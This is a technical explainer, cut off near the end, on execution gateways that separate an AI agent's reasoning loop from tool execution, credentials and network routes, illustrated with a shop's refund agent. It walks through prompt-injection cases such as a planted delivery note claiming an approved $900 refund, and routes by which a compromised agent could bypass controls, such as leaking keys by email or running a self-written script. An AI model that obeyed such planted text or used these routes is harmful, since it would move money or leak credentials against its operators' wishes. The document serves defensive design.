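# Execution gateways for AI agents: keeping the reasoning loop from acting directly

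## From a model's output to an action in the world

An execution gateway is a program that sits between an AI agent and the tools it uses to act. An AI agent is software that uses a language model to work through a task step by step. Some steps change things outside the software, such as sending a payment, emailing a customer, or deleting a file from a server. In most agents, the program that runs the model also carries out whatever the model requests. With a gateway, the agent can only propose an action, and a separate component decides whether to allow it and, if so, carries it out.

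### A tool call in an ordinary agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a network connection or write to a database, so other code does that. *How tool use works*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, describes this as a contract. The developer specifies which operations exist and what their inputs look like, the model outputs a structured request for one of them, and the developer's code (or, for some tools, Anthropic's servers) runs the operation.

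That structured request is a tool call, which consists of a name and some arguments. In the example in Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the model responds to a question about the weather by emitting the name `get_weather` with the argument "San Francisco, CA". The developer's code looks up the weather and returns the result, and the model then writes that it is 15 degrees. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes the same process in five steps, with execution also happening "on the application side".

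The program that drives the round trip is the reasoning loop. Stripped of error handling, it looks roughly like this:

```
context = [instructions, customer_message]
while True:
    reply = model(context, tool_descriptions)
    if reply.tool_call is None:
        break
    call = reply.tool_call
    result = TOOLS[call.name](**call.arguments)
    context += [reply, result]
```

The model's output becomes an action on the line that begins with `result`. Before that line, the tool's name is just a string. The line uses that string to select and run a function, which acts on the world outside the program.

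For example, a shop might run a support agent with three tools. `read_order` looks up an order in the shop's database, `issue_refund` returns money through a payment provider, and `send_email` writes to the customer. A customer complains that the lamp in order 4471 arrived broken. The model emits `read_order` with the order number. The loop parses this output and calls the function of that name, which returns the order details: one lamp, $38, paid by card. The loop adds these details to the context and sends the full context back to the model. The model then emits `issue_refund` with the order number and the amount. The function fetches the shop's payment key from memory and attaches it to a request, and the provider pays because the key is valid. A third call sends an apology by email. The model's next output contains no tool call, so the loop stops.

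Nothing in this sequence requires a person or another program to check the refund before it happens. Developers can add a check, but skipping it is more convenient. Anthropic supplies a "tool runner" that executes tools and returns the results automatically, and Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* recommends that developers handle calls by hand if they need custom control over execution.

The tools do not have to be in the agent's own code either. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open protocol that lets agents discover and call tools offered by servers, so the shop could use a mail company's email tool instead of writing one. The function then runs on someone else's machine, but the loop still sends the call as soon as the model emits it, typically from a process that holds the login for that server. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) observe in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*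 that MCP and similar standards mainly cover authentication, network transport and authorisation, and do less to stop an agent from blindly following instructions it has read.

### What the agent process holds

A process is a running program with its own memory and a user identity that determines which files and devices it may use. Its address space is the memory it can read and write. The operating system keeps unrelated processes out of this memory, but every function and library inside the process shares it. A credential is data, such as a password or a key, that another system accepts as proof that the sender has permission.

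The agent process is the process in which the reasoning loop runs, together with any process it starts. For the shop's agent it contains, among other things:

| In the agent process | Why it is there | What else it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Code of the three tools | The loop calls it | Any code in the process can call `issue_refund` with any arguments |
| Payment key | `issue_refund` attaches it to requests | Any payment operation the provider accepts under that key, for any order |
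| Open network | The process must reach the model, the provider and the mail server | Connections to any other address, including one that collects stolen keys |

The payment provider cannot tell which function inside the process used the key, or why. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) compares uniformly protected information to diamonds in a single vault, where anyone with a copy of the combination can take any of them. Similarly, the shop wanted its agent to refund broken lamps, but it gave the agent's process a key that can be used for anything the key permits.

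The risk is greater if the shop adds a general-purpose tool. Anthropic defines one called `bash`, which runs shell commands. Like any other client tool, it runs in the developer's application. The model's output can then be a program, which may be able to read the key from a file or a setting and contact the payment provider without calling `issue_refund`.

### Why the loop may propose a wrong call

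Sometimes the model makes a mistake. It swaps two digits of an order number, or refunds a whole order when only one of five items was broken. Zhang and colleagues count ambiguous language among the practical obstacles to securing agents, since a misreading can lead to an unintended disclosure. Such errors can happen without an attacker or a software malfunction. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026), which argues for separating reasoning from execution, quotes Microsoft's AI Red Team on how a system can work as designed and still take steps a person would be unlikely to approve, because its permissions were too broad or its limits unclear.

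The second cause is prompt injection, in which text that a model reads as material acts on it as an instruction. Zhang and colleagues trace this to an older problem. Computers store programs and data in the same memory, and attackers have long exploited systems that mistake data for programs, as in injection attacks on websites. The boundary is even weaker in a language model, because its instructions and its data are both text. According to Fokou, the developer's instructions and an attacker's sentence pass through the same attention mechanism (the part of the model that relates each piece of the input to the others), and nothing in the architecture marks one as trusted and the other as content.

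In an example from Zhang and colleagues' paper, a user asks an AI travel agent for a five-day trip to Paris. The agent queries a flight-search tool that an attacker controls, and a note field in the reply tells it to authorise a $500 payment to the attacker's account. An undefended agent may make the payment. In the shop, a customer could try a similar attack by typing into the delivery notes that support staff have approved a $900 refund for the order. `read_order` returns the notes with the rest of the order, so the claim enters the context alongside the shop's own instructions.

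Adding an instruction that tells the model to ignore commands in customer data probably helps to some degree. But the instruction reaches the model through the same channel as the attack, so it depends on the model weighing the two correctly every time. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which defences against prompt injection failed about 85 percent of the time, even on advanced models. Models have changed since 2025 and the figure may well be out of date, so the lack of a boundary between instructions and data is the stronger part of the argument.

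Finally, a model may have acquired goals in training that differ from the user's. A support model whose training rewarded customer satisfaction might learn to refund anyone who sounds upset enough. Fokou's threat model covers this case but doesn't examine it closely. It treats the agent process as fully untrusted and assumes nothing about the model's safety training or alignment, because the protection has to hold even if these have failed entirely. This simplification is useful to someone designing the protection, since a typing error, a planted sentence and a bad goal can all produce the same well-formed call to `issue_refund`, and the function that receives it can't distinguish them.

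### Three older ideas

Designers of operating systems faced a version of this problem more than fifty years ago. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, but the usual defence, a barrier around the machine and all its users, did not protect against a malicious user already inside. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's answer, the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by any program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program may do. You can picture the list as a table with a row for each program or user, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted operations in the cells.

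Anderson set three requirements for the checking mechanism: it must be tamperproof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely. He applied them to a mainframe, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but whenever a program needed input or output, the operating system took over, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. The check was therefore not always in force. If the operating system itself is counted as part of the checking mechanism, the mechanism fails the third requirement, because 200,000 or 300,000 instructions are far too many to verify.

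Anderson held that programs exempt from the check become part of the security apparatus and must meet the same standards. This is an early form of what engineers now call the trusted computing base, which is all the components whose failure would break a guarantee. They try to keep it small because every part of it needs inspection. Suppose the shop wants to guarantee that no refund exceeds the value of its order. In the ordinary design, the trusted computing base for that guarantee includes the reasoning loop and every library in the agent process. If the agent has a shell tool, the trusted computing base also includes the model, which nobody knows how to verify to Anderson's standard.

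Saltzer and Schroeder gave the second requirement its usual name, complete mediation. *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the first part of their paper, defines it to mean that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." They concluded that the rule applies during start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as in normal running, and that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They also concluded that designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering an earlier answer, since the authority may have changed since then. For example, an order that was eligible for a refund at nine o'clock is no longer eligible at ten if the shop refunded it at half past nine.

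Two other principles from the same list matter for agents. Least privilege gives each program only the permissions its job requires. Fail-safe defaults start from no access and add permissions explicitly, so a mistake tends to cause a refusal, which somebody notices, rather than unintended access, which may go unnoticed for years. Saltzer and Schroeder offered the principles as warnings of likely trouble rather than absolute rules, because no one knew how to build a large system without flaws.

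The third idea, privilege separation, is the closest in structure to a gateway. (Saltzer and Schroeder's "separation of privilege" is a different idea, requiring two keys to open a lock.) Provos, Friedl and Honeyman applied privilege separation to OpenSSH, the widely used software for logging in to a computer over a network, in *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (2003). An OpenSSH server has to accept data from strangers, and it also needs the highest privileges on the machine to prove the server's identity, check passwords and set up login sessions. When one process did all of this, a programming error anywhere in it could give an attacker control of the machine.

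Provos and colleagues split the server into an unprivileged process and a privileged one, called the monitor. The unprivileged process handles all the network traffic. Until the user has logged in, it runs under an otherwise unused identity and has an empty directory in place of the file system, so an attacker who takes it over finds very little there. The monitor never reads from the network. It receives requests over a private channel, performs those allowed at that stage of the login, and returns the results. For example, it verifies the password and returns only success or failure. After login, it opens a terminal for the session and gives the unprivileged process access to that terminal alone. The list of valid requests is short, with only two at the start of the login, and the monitor shuts down if it receives a request that isn't valid at the current stage.

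The handling of the server's private key carries over most directly to AI agents. The unprivileged process needs signatures made with that key, so it submits the data to the monitor, which signs it and keeps the key. Provos and colleagues ruled out the obvious interface, which would let the process fetch the key and sign for itself.

"Preventing Privilege Escalation" offers fairly strong evidence, for a design paper, that privilege separation works. It examines five known security flaws in OpenSSH and its libraries, each of which could give an attacker full control, and finds that privilege separation contained them all, including some that were unknown when it was implemented. About two thirds of the code, counting libraries, now ran without special privilege. The paper infers that two thirds of future errors would not give an attacker special privilege, which it calls a back-of-the-envelope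 estimate and which assumes that errors are spread evenly through the code. The change required modifying only about 2 percent of the existing lines and adding some three thousand new ones, and login time rose slightly, from 0.767 to 0.774 seconds. OpenSSH has since made privilege separation mandatory.

Provos and colleagues describe several limits of privilege separation. An attacker who controls the unprivileged process can still open local network connections unless another mechanism blocks them. The attacker can also target the channel to the monitor, so the monitor checks requests strictly and accepts only a few kinds. After a user logs in, the unprivileged process holds all of that user's ordinary rights, so whoever takes it over can do anything the user could.

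Fokou applies the scheme to agents. The process that runs the reasoning loop is the unprivileged part, a separate execution engine serves as the monitor, and a defined interface connects them. In the shop, the payment key would sit where OpenSSH keeps its private key, in a process that the model's output can reach only by submitting a request. The execution gateway is the component that receives the request and decides on it.

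## What makes a gateway the sole executor

A gateway in front of the payment provider does little for the shop if the agent can also issue refunds some other way. A gateway is the sole executor for a kind of effect, such as refunds, when three conditions hold for the agent process:

1. It has neither the code to perform the effect nor the operating system's permission to perform it.
2. It has no credential that the target accepts.
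3. It has no route to the target except through the gateway.

Anyone who calls a gateway the sole executor has to state which kind of effect they mean, because every agent process causes some effects by itself. For example, it sends the whole conversation to the company that runs the model. A gateway can be the sole executor for refunds without controlling that traffic.

### The refund agent with one condition missing

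Suppose the shop moves `issue_refund` and the payment key into a gateway and blocks the agent's network, but the agent process can still write to a shared folder. Every night an accounting program collects refund requests from that folder and pays them with its own key. If a hijacked agent saves a $900 refund request there, the accounting program pays it, even though the agent process never held a key or contacted the provider. The permission condition also has to cover the gateway's own files, since a process that can edit the policy can raise the refund limit and then submit an ordinary call.

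Most of the protection in this condition comes from withholding permissions rather than removing code. Deleting `issue_refund` from the agent process prevents accidents, but a process that can run a shell can write the function again. If the function stays in a process that has no permission, key or route, calling it does nothing.

Suppose the shop gets everything right except that it leaves the payment key in a settings file. The agent cannot reach the payment provider to use the key, but it can send the key to someone else, perhaps in an apology email that the gateway allows. The recipient can then issue refunds from their own computer. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) cites the internet standard for bearer tokens (credentials that work for whoever presents them), which warns of this risk.

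If only the route condition is missing, the agent has no key and no useful permissions, but its network is open. A strict target can make up for this omission, unlike the other two. The provider rejects requests without a key, for example, so refunds may well be safe for now. But an old refund service inside the shop's network might trust any caller on that network. The agent could also later read text that contains a key.

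### OpenParallax: a loop without tools

OpenParallax, the open-source program that accompanies Fokou's paper, is a personal assistant that runs on the user's computer. One program file starts three operating-system processes: an engine, an agent, and a manager that handles restarts and crashes.

The agent process builds the prompt, calls the model, keeps the conversation and reads the model's tool calls. It forwards each call to the engine over gRPC, which lets one program call a fixed set of functions in another. The engine contains the code that writes files, runs shell commands, controls a browser, makes web requests and contacts MCP servers. Even the chat window connects to the engine rather than to the agent. The agent and the engine share no memory or open files. The agent receives a random token when it starts and must present it before the engine will accept its messages, so another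 program on the machine can't easily pose as the agent.

According to OpenParallax's documentation, the agent process has no file-writing code, no shell and no web client for tools. Even a fully compromised agent can only send `ToolCallProposed` messages.

That describes the code as written, but an attacker who exploits a bug in one of the agent's libraries can introduce new code. The operating system then has to stop the attacker, and according to the documentation, the protection differs considerably between platforms. On recent versions of Linux, the agent can read its workspace but not change it, and it can connect only to the model's provider and the engine. On Windows, it cannot start other processes, but nothing restricts its access to files or the network. If the operating system doesn't support the restrictions, the agent starts anyway and logs the gap. Fokou's paper describes stricter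 behaviour, in which the program tests its own confinement and refuses to start if a test fails. Going by the documentation, OpenParallax on Windows meets the permission condition only as long as nobody runs foreign code in the agent process.

### CapSeal: using a key on the agent's behalf

CapSeal keeps credentials out of the agent's hands. Agents commonly read their keys from files or environment variables (settings that a process receives when it starts), so they can reveal a key as easily as use it. In CapSeal, a broker on the same machine holds the keys. The agent refers to a key by name and requests permission to use it in one narrow way. In Jin and colleagues' example, it asks to send POST requests to a single path at `api.example.com`, with a body in a declared format. If the broker approves, it returns a handle that works only in the current session. When the agent invokes the handle,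 the broker adds the key to the request, sends it, and removes any credentials from the response before passing it back.

An easier design would be a general proxy that attaches the key to whatever passes through it. Jin and colleagues decided against one because the agent could still redirect requests and change their contents. In the shop, an agent that could send any request through such a proxy could refund any order without ever seeing the payment key.

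Jin and colleagues made a similar choice for SSH, the remote-login protocol that OpenSSH implements. People often lend an SSH key by providing a channel that returns signatures made with it. The OpenSSH monitor described earlier does much the same with the server's own key. Jin and colleagues judged that misuse of such a channel would be too hard to limit when an AI agent is using it, so their broker logs in and runs the command itself. It accepts only commands that begin with an approved prefix, limits the number of arguments, and checks that the remote machine is the expected one.

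Tests of CapSeal support the claim that it keeps secrets from leaking, but not that it prevents their misuse. The tests compared CapSeal with two baselines that gave the agent its secrets directly. When prompts tried to extract the key for a web service, both baselines leaked it every time and CapSeal never did. When prompts tried to get the agent to use a key for something unauthorised, the agent never did so, even with the baselines, so the tests can't show whether CapSeal's broker would have stopped it. Mediation added only about 0.15 milliseconds to a typical web request, though the target was on the same machine.

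CapSeal (Jin et al.) relies on its environment for the other two conditions. It assumes that the operating system isolates the agent from the broker and that the attacker has no administrator rights.

### The Sovereign Execution Broker: a target that refuses everyone else

A firewall can block the agent's routes to a target where they start. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system that blocks them at the target, which rejects every caller on the agents' side except the broker.

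He and Yu designed the broker for agents that manage cloud infrastructure. In their running example, an agent proposes opening port 443 on a firewall to a range of internal addresses. A separate admission service examines the proposal and signs a certificate describing exactly that change. The broker verifies the certificate and compares it with the request. It then obtains a short-lived credential for that operation on that firewall, makes the change and records the result.

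The target system's configuration prevents the agent from bypassing the broker. On AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, organisation-wide rules deny high-risk changes unless the request comes from the broker or from a session the broker created. The agent's own account can read the system's state and submit proposals. AWS's permission language cannot express some details, such as a particular port number in certain requests, so those requests also pass through the broker's proxy, which reads their contents. On Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines, the agent's account has no permission to create, change or delete protected resources.

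He and Yu prove that, under stated assumptions, an untrusted agent cannot change production infrastructure unless its request matches a valid certificate. In the proof, a direct call that bypasses the broker fails because the agent has no standing credential and the target rejects everyone but the broker. The theorem assumes both conditions, so it adds little to them on this point. In practice, somebody has to find every old key and account that can make changes and remove that access, which He and Yu acknowledge is complex in existing environments.

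The experiments have the same gap. The broker blocked all nine kinds of injected attack and fault, with a thousand cases of each. These included forged, expired and repeated requests, but not direct calls to the cloud that bypass the broker. A smaller exposure is that AWS credentials of this type last at least 900 seconds, so anyone who obtains a leaked one may be able to use it within its narrow scope for up to fifteen minutes.

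The shop could do the equivalent by creating a new payment key for the gateway and canceling every earlier key. If the payment provider can restrict a key to particular network addresses, the shop could also limit the new key to the gateway's address.

### Similar controls

Several common security tools resemble a gateway, and many gateways contain them. On their own, they meet few of the conditions.

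| Control | No permission | No credential | No other route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around the agent process | Yes, for local effects | Only if nobody puts a key inside | Only if it restricts the network |
| Output filter | No | No | No |
| Action log | No | No | No |
| Credential vault | No | Only if it keeps the key and limits its use | No |
| Advisory policy service | No | No | No |
| Gateway as sole executor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

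A sandbox, which limits what the programs inside it can touch, comes closest, but it sets a boundary for a whole process and doesn't check individual calls. If it allows connections to the payment provider, it allows both a $38 refund and a $900 one. Fokou points out that existing products also mostly confine model-written code or third-party apps, and leave the reasoning loop outside the sandbox with its tools.

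An output filter blocks model output that looks harmful. The loop still has the code, the key and the route it needs to act, so the filter works only while the loop sends everything through it. Fokou adds that harm often depends on context that a text filter doesn't have, since deleting a temporary file looks much like deleting a configuration file. An action log records actions only after they happen, so it can't stop a refund before the money has gone.

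A credential vault stores secrets such as a payment key. If it gives the key to any agent process that requests it, the process still ends up holding the key, and only its storage has improved. Some vaults perform operations with a key and never release it. Jin and colleagues note that these products assume the requesting application is trustworthy, and an agent that may have read a planted instruction doesn't fit that assumption.

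A policy service checks whether an action is allowed, such as an agent refunding an order. Open Policy Agent is a widely used example, and He and Yu include it in their comparison of existing controls. If the service only returns a decision, the calling program must wait for that decision and enforce it, and a compromised loop can skip the check. He and Yu make the same point about the certificates in their own system, which an agent with standing credentials could ignore if no broker enforced them.

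### Partial coverage and general-purpose tools

Suppose the shop installs a proxy that checks every MCP call. The proxy checks `send_email`, which comes from an MCP server, but not `issue_refund`, which is still an ordinary function in the agent process. The proxy is therefore not the sole executor for refunds. It may be the sole executor for email, but not if the agent also has a shell and an open network, because the agent can then contact a mail server without using `send_email`. Determining whether a gateway is the sole executor for an effect requires looking for every way to cause that effect, not just listing the tools the gateway covers.

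Anthropic's *Permission policies* gives a real example of partial coverage. In Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for running agents, a developer can set policies that require approval before built-in and MCP tools run, but these policies don't cover custom tools, which the developer's own application runs. If the shop set every policy to require approval but wrote `issue_refund` as a custom tool, refunds would go ahead without approval unless the shop's application had its own check. By default, MCP tools wait for approval and built-in tools run automatically.

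A general shell tool is a harder problem because the gateway receives only the command, and the effect depends on what that command runs. This is true even when the agent process satisfies all three conditions and every command goes through the gateway. Fokou concedes this limitation in OpenParallax. A compromised agent can ask the engine to save a script and then run `python script.py`. The engine checks the file write and the command, but doesn't inspect the script's logic before running it.

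In effect, the agent's code is now running on the gateway's side of the boundary, perhaps with access to the gateway's keys. When applying the definition, any process that runs model-written code should count as part of the agent process, whichever component started it. By that standard, a gateway that runs such code with its own permissions isn't the sole executor. The shop could run the shell in a separate sandbox that has no keys and can reach only the gateway, or replace the shell with a few fixed commands, as CapSeal does for SSH.

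### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Managed Agents, which Anthropic described in April 2026, runs model-written code in its own sandbox. In the original design, according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, one container (an isolated environment for running programs) held the reasoning loop, the model's code and the credentials. An attacker could therefore expose the credentials by planting an instruction that got the model to read its own environment. Anthropic considered giving the agent tokens with fewer rights, but that would have meant guessing what an increasingly capable model could not do with them.

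Anthropic moved the loop out of the container. The loop now uses the container as a tool, sending it a name and an input and receiving text in return. A vault outside the container holds the credentials for MCP services. When the model calls an MCP tool, the call goes to a proxy, along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy fetches the credential from the vault and contacts the service, so the loop never receives the credential. Sessions also no longer had to wait for a container before the model could start work, which cut the median wait for the first output by about 60 percent.

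The main boundary in this design is around the generated code, which has no credentials for MCP services. The code's network access depends on a setting. Anthropic's documentation describes a `limited` mode, which allows connections only to listed hosts and a few optional extras, and an `unrestricted` mode, which allows almost any connection. The reasoning loop is on the trusted side of the boundary. *Scaling Managed Agents* describes the proxy as supplying credentials and making calls, but doesn't mention it checking whether they should be allowed, so a faulty loop could presumably have any available MCP call carried out.

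OpenParallax puts the loop on the untrusted side. This difference matters less when the model emits a bad call, because the call is still only data and a check in a trusted loop could stop it as well as a check in a separate engine. It matters more if an attacker takes over the program that runs the loop, because OpenParallax's engine would still check whatever that program sent. Anthropic's layout makes such a takeover harder than before, since model-written code no longer runs beside the loop, but the loop remains part of the trusted computing base.

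Different organisations can also run the loop and the tools. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes an option that keeps the loop on Anthropic's servers while the tools run on infrastructure the customer controls, behind the customer's own network rules. A shop that chose this option could put its own gateway between those tools and the payment provider.

The credential condition needs careful reading because an agent may be able to use a key it cannot see. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* explains how to give command-line programs in the sandbox a placeholder instead of a key. When a program sends the placeholder to an approved host, the service replaces it with the real key after the request leaves the sandbox. The agent never sees the key, and a thief who copied the placeholder would gain little. But any program in the sandbox can still make any request to that host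 that the key permits.

Under this definition, the placeholder therefore counts as a credential that the target accepts. It protects the key from theft but does not limit what the agent does with it. Anthropic also warns that if a program uses the key to obtain a session token, the token arrives in the sandbox unredacted. The agent then holds an ordinary credential.

### Can an executor be unable to reason?

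Fokou asks for more than the three conditions. Under his principle of Cognitive-Executive Separation, the part of the system that reasons must be unable to execute, and the part that executes must be unable to reason. OpenParallax violates the second requirement, taken literally, because its engine asks a language model whether some proposed calls are safe. The paper describes the engine as having no reasoning model but acknowledges that it calls one for these checks.

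The validator shares the engine process with the functions that write files and send requests, and the paper elsewhere criticises controls that depend on separation within a single process. This weakens the possible defence that those functions do no reasoning and leave the judging to the validator.

The principle makes more sense when read as a limit on the gateway's reasoning, which may judge actions but not plan them. The model that judges a call receives the action's type and contents. It has no conversation history and no tools, so it can return a verdict on a call but can't propose one. A planted sentence might lead it to allow a $900 refund that the agent had requested, but couldn't make it issue a refund that nobody had requested.

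This version is weaker, but it keeps the main benefit because the gateway still does not plan its own actions. If it did, it would be a second agent, vulnerable to the same attacks as the first and holding the payment key. OpenParallax gives up Anderson's requirement that the checking mechanism be small enough to verify completely, because the model is part of the trusted computing base whenever its verdict decides a call. Fokou limits the reliance on the model by letting fixed rules settle most cases and by capping the model's evaluations, at 100 a day by default.

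Fokou's judging model is given almost no information about the task, which leaves an attacker fewer ways to influence it but also means that it sometimes misjudges an ambiguous call. The `auto` setting in Anthropic's permission policies, by contrast, considers the agent's earlier calls and what the user has asked for, so it could recognise that a refund for a broken lamp fits the conversation. But it treats user messages as evidence of what the user wants, so if an application passes on an untrusted customer's text as a user message, the customer can help to get a call allowed. The shop's support agent would receive such text all day. For tools that the shop would not let a customer operate unsupervised, Anthropic recommends requiring approval for every call.

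## What happens to one tool call at the gateway

Dana works on the shop's support desk. A customer tells her that a desk fan arrived with a cracked base, and she asks the support agent to sort it out. The agent reads order 4502, finds that the fan cost $40, and the model emits a call to `issue_refund`. The agent process has no payment key and no route to the payment provider, so it sends the call to the gateway:

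```
{
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments": {
    "order_id": " 4502",
    "amount": "40.00",
    "currency": "usd",
    "reason": "Fan arrived with a cracked base"
  },
  "token": "(signed: support-agent, acting for dana)"
}
```

The gateway then works through these steps:

1. Authenticate the agent and the person it acts for.
2. Put the arguments in one standard form.
3. Check them against the tool's schema.
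4. Evaluate the policy.
5. Hold the call for a person's approval, if the policy requires it.
6. Attach the credential.
7. Send the request to the payment provider.
8. Filter the result and return it.
9. Complete the log entry.

*How DoorDash Built a Centralized Gateway for AI Agent-Tool Access* (Kodwani and Vlasov, 2026) describes a similar sequence at the delivery company DoorDash. The gateway authenticates the caller, checks authorisation, adds the credential, routes the call and records it. The order matters because a check protects only the steps after it, and only if nothing later changes the checked data.

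### The person and the agent

The token has to identify both Dana and the agent. If the gateway skipped this step, any program on the shop's network could request refunds. If the token identified only the agent, everyone who can message the agent would gain its rights, including a warehouse worker who shouldn't be able to issue refunds. If it identified only Dana, the agent could do anything Dana can, including change prices.

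Snap's *MCP Gateway*, a 2026 post by the company behind Snapchat, describes two failures that led its engineers to require both identities. One of the first MCP servers they tested worked on an engineer's own machine, but when they connected it to a central gateway, an internal service refused the call because it came with the MCP server's service account (an identity for a program) instead of the engineer's identity. In another test, an agent on a remote machine opened a pull request (a proposed code change) for an engineer, but the request appeared to come from the agent's GitHub app. This second failure seems more worrying because the pull request went through under the wrong name, while the refused call was a nuisance that showed up immediately.

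This was because Snap's internal services authenticate each other one hop at a time. If service A calls B and B calls C, then C can identify B but not A. An agent adds another hop, and Snap had no trusted way to carry the person's identity across it.

Snap allows an agent to make a call on someone's behalf only if both that person and the agent have permission to make it. A signed token, which Snap calls an Agent Attestation Token, identifies the original requester and the agent making the call. Only a few trusted services can obtain a token that names someone else as the requester, because otherwise a hijacked agent could name a manager. These services must first verify the requester's identity. For a request that starts in Slack, they verify Slack's signature on the message and look up the sender.

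For restricted tools, the gateway checks both the person's access and the agent's. An agent with access to one team's tool can't use it for somebody outside that team, and it can use only the tools Snap has granted it, even if its user has access to more. Agents start with read-only permissions, and a destructive tool needs approval from both the agent's team and the tool's owner. Snap's account shows that the rule is workable on a service with millions of calls a week, but Snap reports no test of the rule, so we don't know how many bad calls it stops.

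Cloudflare, which runs network services, gives the agent's identity a smaller role. Roe-Meschke and Johnson explain in *WriteGuard* that Cloudflare's internal agents use the permissions of the employee they work for, because separate agent accounts would mean a second set of permissions to manage. A shared layer labels each write with the agent's session and can disable individual tools. In their hypothetical example, an engineer named Joe closes some tickets by hand while his background agent closes thousands more under his name, and the labels would let his colleagues tell which were which. The agent could still use permissions of Joe's that its task didn't need, unless somebody had disabled the relevant tool.

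OAuth, a widely used protocol for granting limited access, already lets a program exchange a person's token for a narrower one, so developers don't have to invent a token format. Ping Identity's *Identity for AI* uses the `act` field in such a token to preserve the delegation chain from the person to the agent.

### One form for the arguments

The gateway next parses the arguments once and writes them in a standard form, a step that engineers call canonicalisation. The order number loses its stray space, the amount becomes a whole number of cents, and the currency code becomes upper case:

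```
{
  "order_id": "4502",
  "amount_cents": 4000,
  "currency": "USD",
  "reason": "Fan arrived with a cracked base"
}
```

Every later step uses this parsed version. If each component parsed the original text itself, two of them could read it differently. For example, a JSON request can contain `amount` twice, and some parsers keep the first value while others keep the last. The policy service might then allow $40 while the payment function sends $900. The gateway should also authenticate the caller before parsing the request, because otherwise anyone who can reach it can send malformed input to the parser.

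The gateway checks the call's arguments against the tool's schema, which describes what the tool accepts. For `issue_refund`, the schema requires an order number, a positive whole number of cents and a three-letter currency code, and allows a reason. Without this check, a refund of minus $40 would satisfy a rule that only sets an upper limit, and a careless payment provider might charge the customer. The check has to come before the policy because a rule against oversized refunds may not work if the amount is missing or is a word.

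*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) has the gate reject a faulty call if repairing it would change a protected field, such as the one that determines which file an action changes. In a refund call, rewriting "40.00" as 4,000 cents keeps the meaning, but filling in a missing amount from the order total would create a refund that the agent never proposed. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, has one of its servers strip unexpected fields, log them and continue. For refunds, rejecting the call is probably safer, since an unexpected field called `destination_account` suggests that something has gone wrong upstream.

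### A policy that refuses by default

The shop's rules for orders could look like this:

```
default: refuse

order  = look up order_id in the shop's database
total  = order.refunded_cents + amount_cents
caller = person is on the support desk AND agent is support-agent

allow  read_order    if caller

refuse issue_refund  if total > order.paid_cents
allow  issue_refund  if caller AND currency is USD AND total <= 10000
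hold   issue_refund  if caller AND currency is USD AND total > 10000
                     approver: a support manager other than the person
                     expires:  after 30 minutes

a matching refuse rule overrides allow and hold
```

The gateway allows a refund if the order's total refunds stay at or below $100, and otherwise holds it for a manager. If the limit applied to each call instead, the agent could refund a $900 order in nine calls without asking anyone.

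The gateway looks up the order itself instead of relying on what the agent reports about it. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles written policies into checks on tool calls. It similarly takes the facts for its rules only from the results of real tool calls and the user's messages, so the model can't make a refund eligible by writing that it is.

The first line of the policy applies Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, so if the shop adds an `issue_store_credit` tool without writing a rule for it, the gateway refuses any call to it. Microsoft's draft shows how easy it is to get this default wrong. Under its design principles, unknown agents have no tool access until someone grants it, but its configuration treats an empty list of allowed tools as permission to use all of them.

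Refusals also need priority over permissions. In AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, a rule that forbids a call always overrides one that permits it. *Agentao* (2026), a system for running agents, evaluates some refusals before its ordinary rules so that a broad permission can't override them.

*KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) runs its faster checks first. Its gate looks the tool up in a list, then compares two integers, and contacts an outside service only if the call has passed both checks. This saves time without weakening the protection, because a call must still pass every check.

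A policy can have bugs like any other program. InfoQ's *Building a Least-Privilege AI Agent Gateway for Infrastructure Automation* describes a rule that permits deployments on weekdays from 09:00 to 17:00 UTC, but the accompanying code uses New York time, which is four or five hours behind. AWS recommends first running new policies in a mode that logs decisions without enforcing them, which could expose a mistake like this.

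Dana's refund meets the rule for small amounts, so the gateway writes a decision record:

```
{
  "call_id": "c-7f31",
  "person": "dana",
  "agent": "support-agent",
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "arguments_digest": "sha256:9c1e...",
  "decision": "allow",
  "rule": "refund-up-to-100",
  "policy_version": "14",
  "decided_at": "2026-10-12T10:04:07Z"
}
```

The digest is a short fingerprint computed from the arguments in their standard form. If anyone changes a single digit of the amount, the digest no longer matches.

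### What exactly an approval covers

A $40 refund doesn't need a manager's approval, but suppose a customer's $900 order, number 4519, includes a $140 air purifier that arrives broken. The agent proposes a $140 refund and the gateway holds it. Luis, a support manager, looks at the customer's photo and approves the refund. The agent then reads a planted note and submits a refund for the full $900, attaching Luis's approval. If the approval covers "refunds on order 4519" or "this session", the shop loses $900 even though Luis only approved $140.

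*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) argues that an approval must be tied to the exact action that runs. Its precedent is a European payment rule that links a payer's code to the amount and the payee, so nobody can use it for a different transaction. The paper applies the same test to common approval steps for agents. Anyone who can write in the agent's chat can answer a "reply yes to continue" prompt. A separate approval card is better, but if the agent writes its text, the person approves a description rather than an action. The card could show $14 while the call contains 14,000 cents ($140). The gateway therefore has to use the arguments it will send to write the text Luis sees.

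An approval record for the air purifier might contain:

```
{
  "call_id": "c-7f52",
  "arguments_digest": "sha256:41ab...",
  "person": "dana",
  "agent": "support-agent",
  "approved_by": "luis",
  "expires_at": "2026-10-12T11:00:00Z",
  "uses_left": 1
}
```

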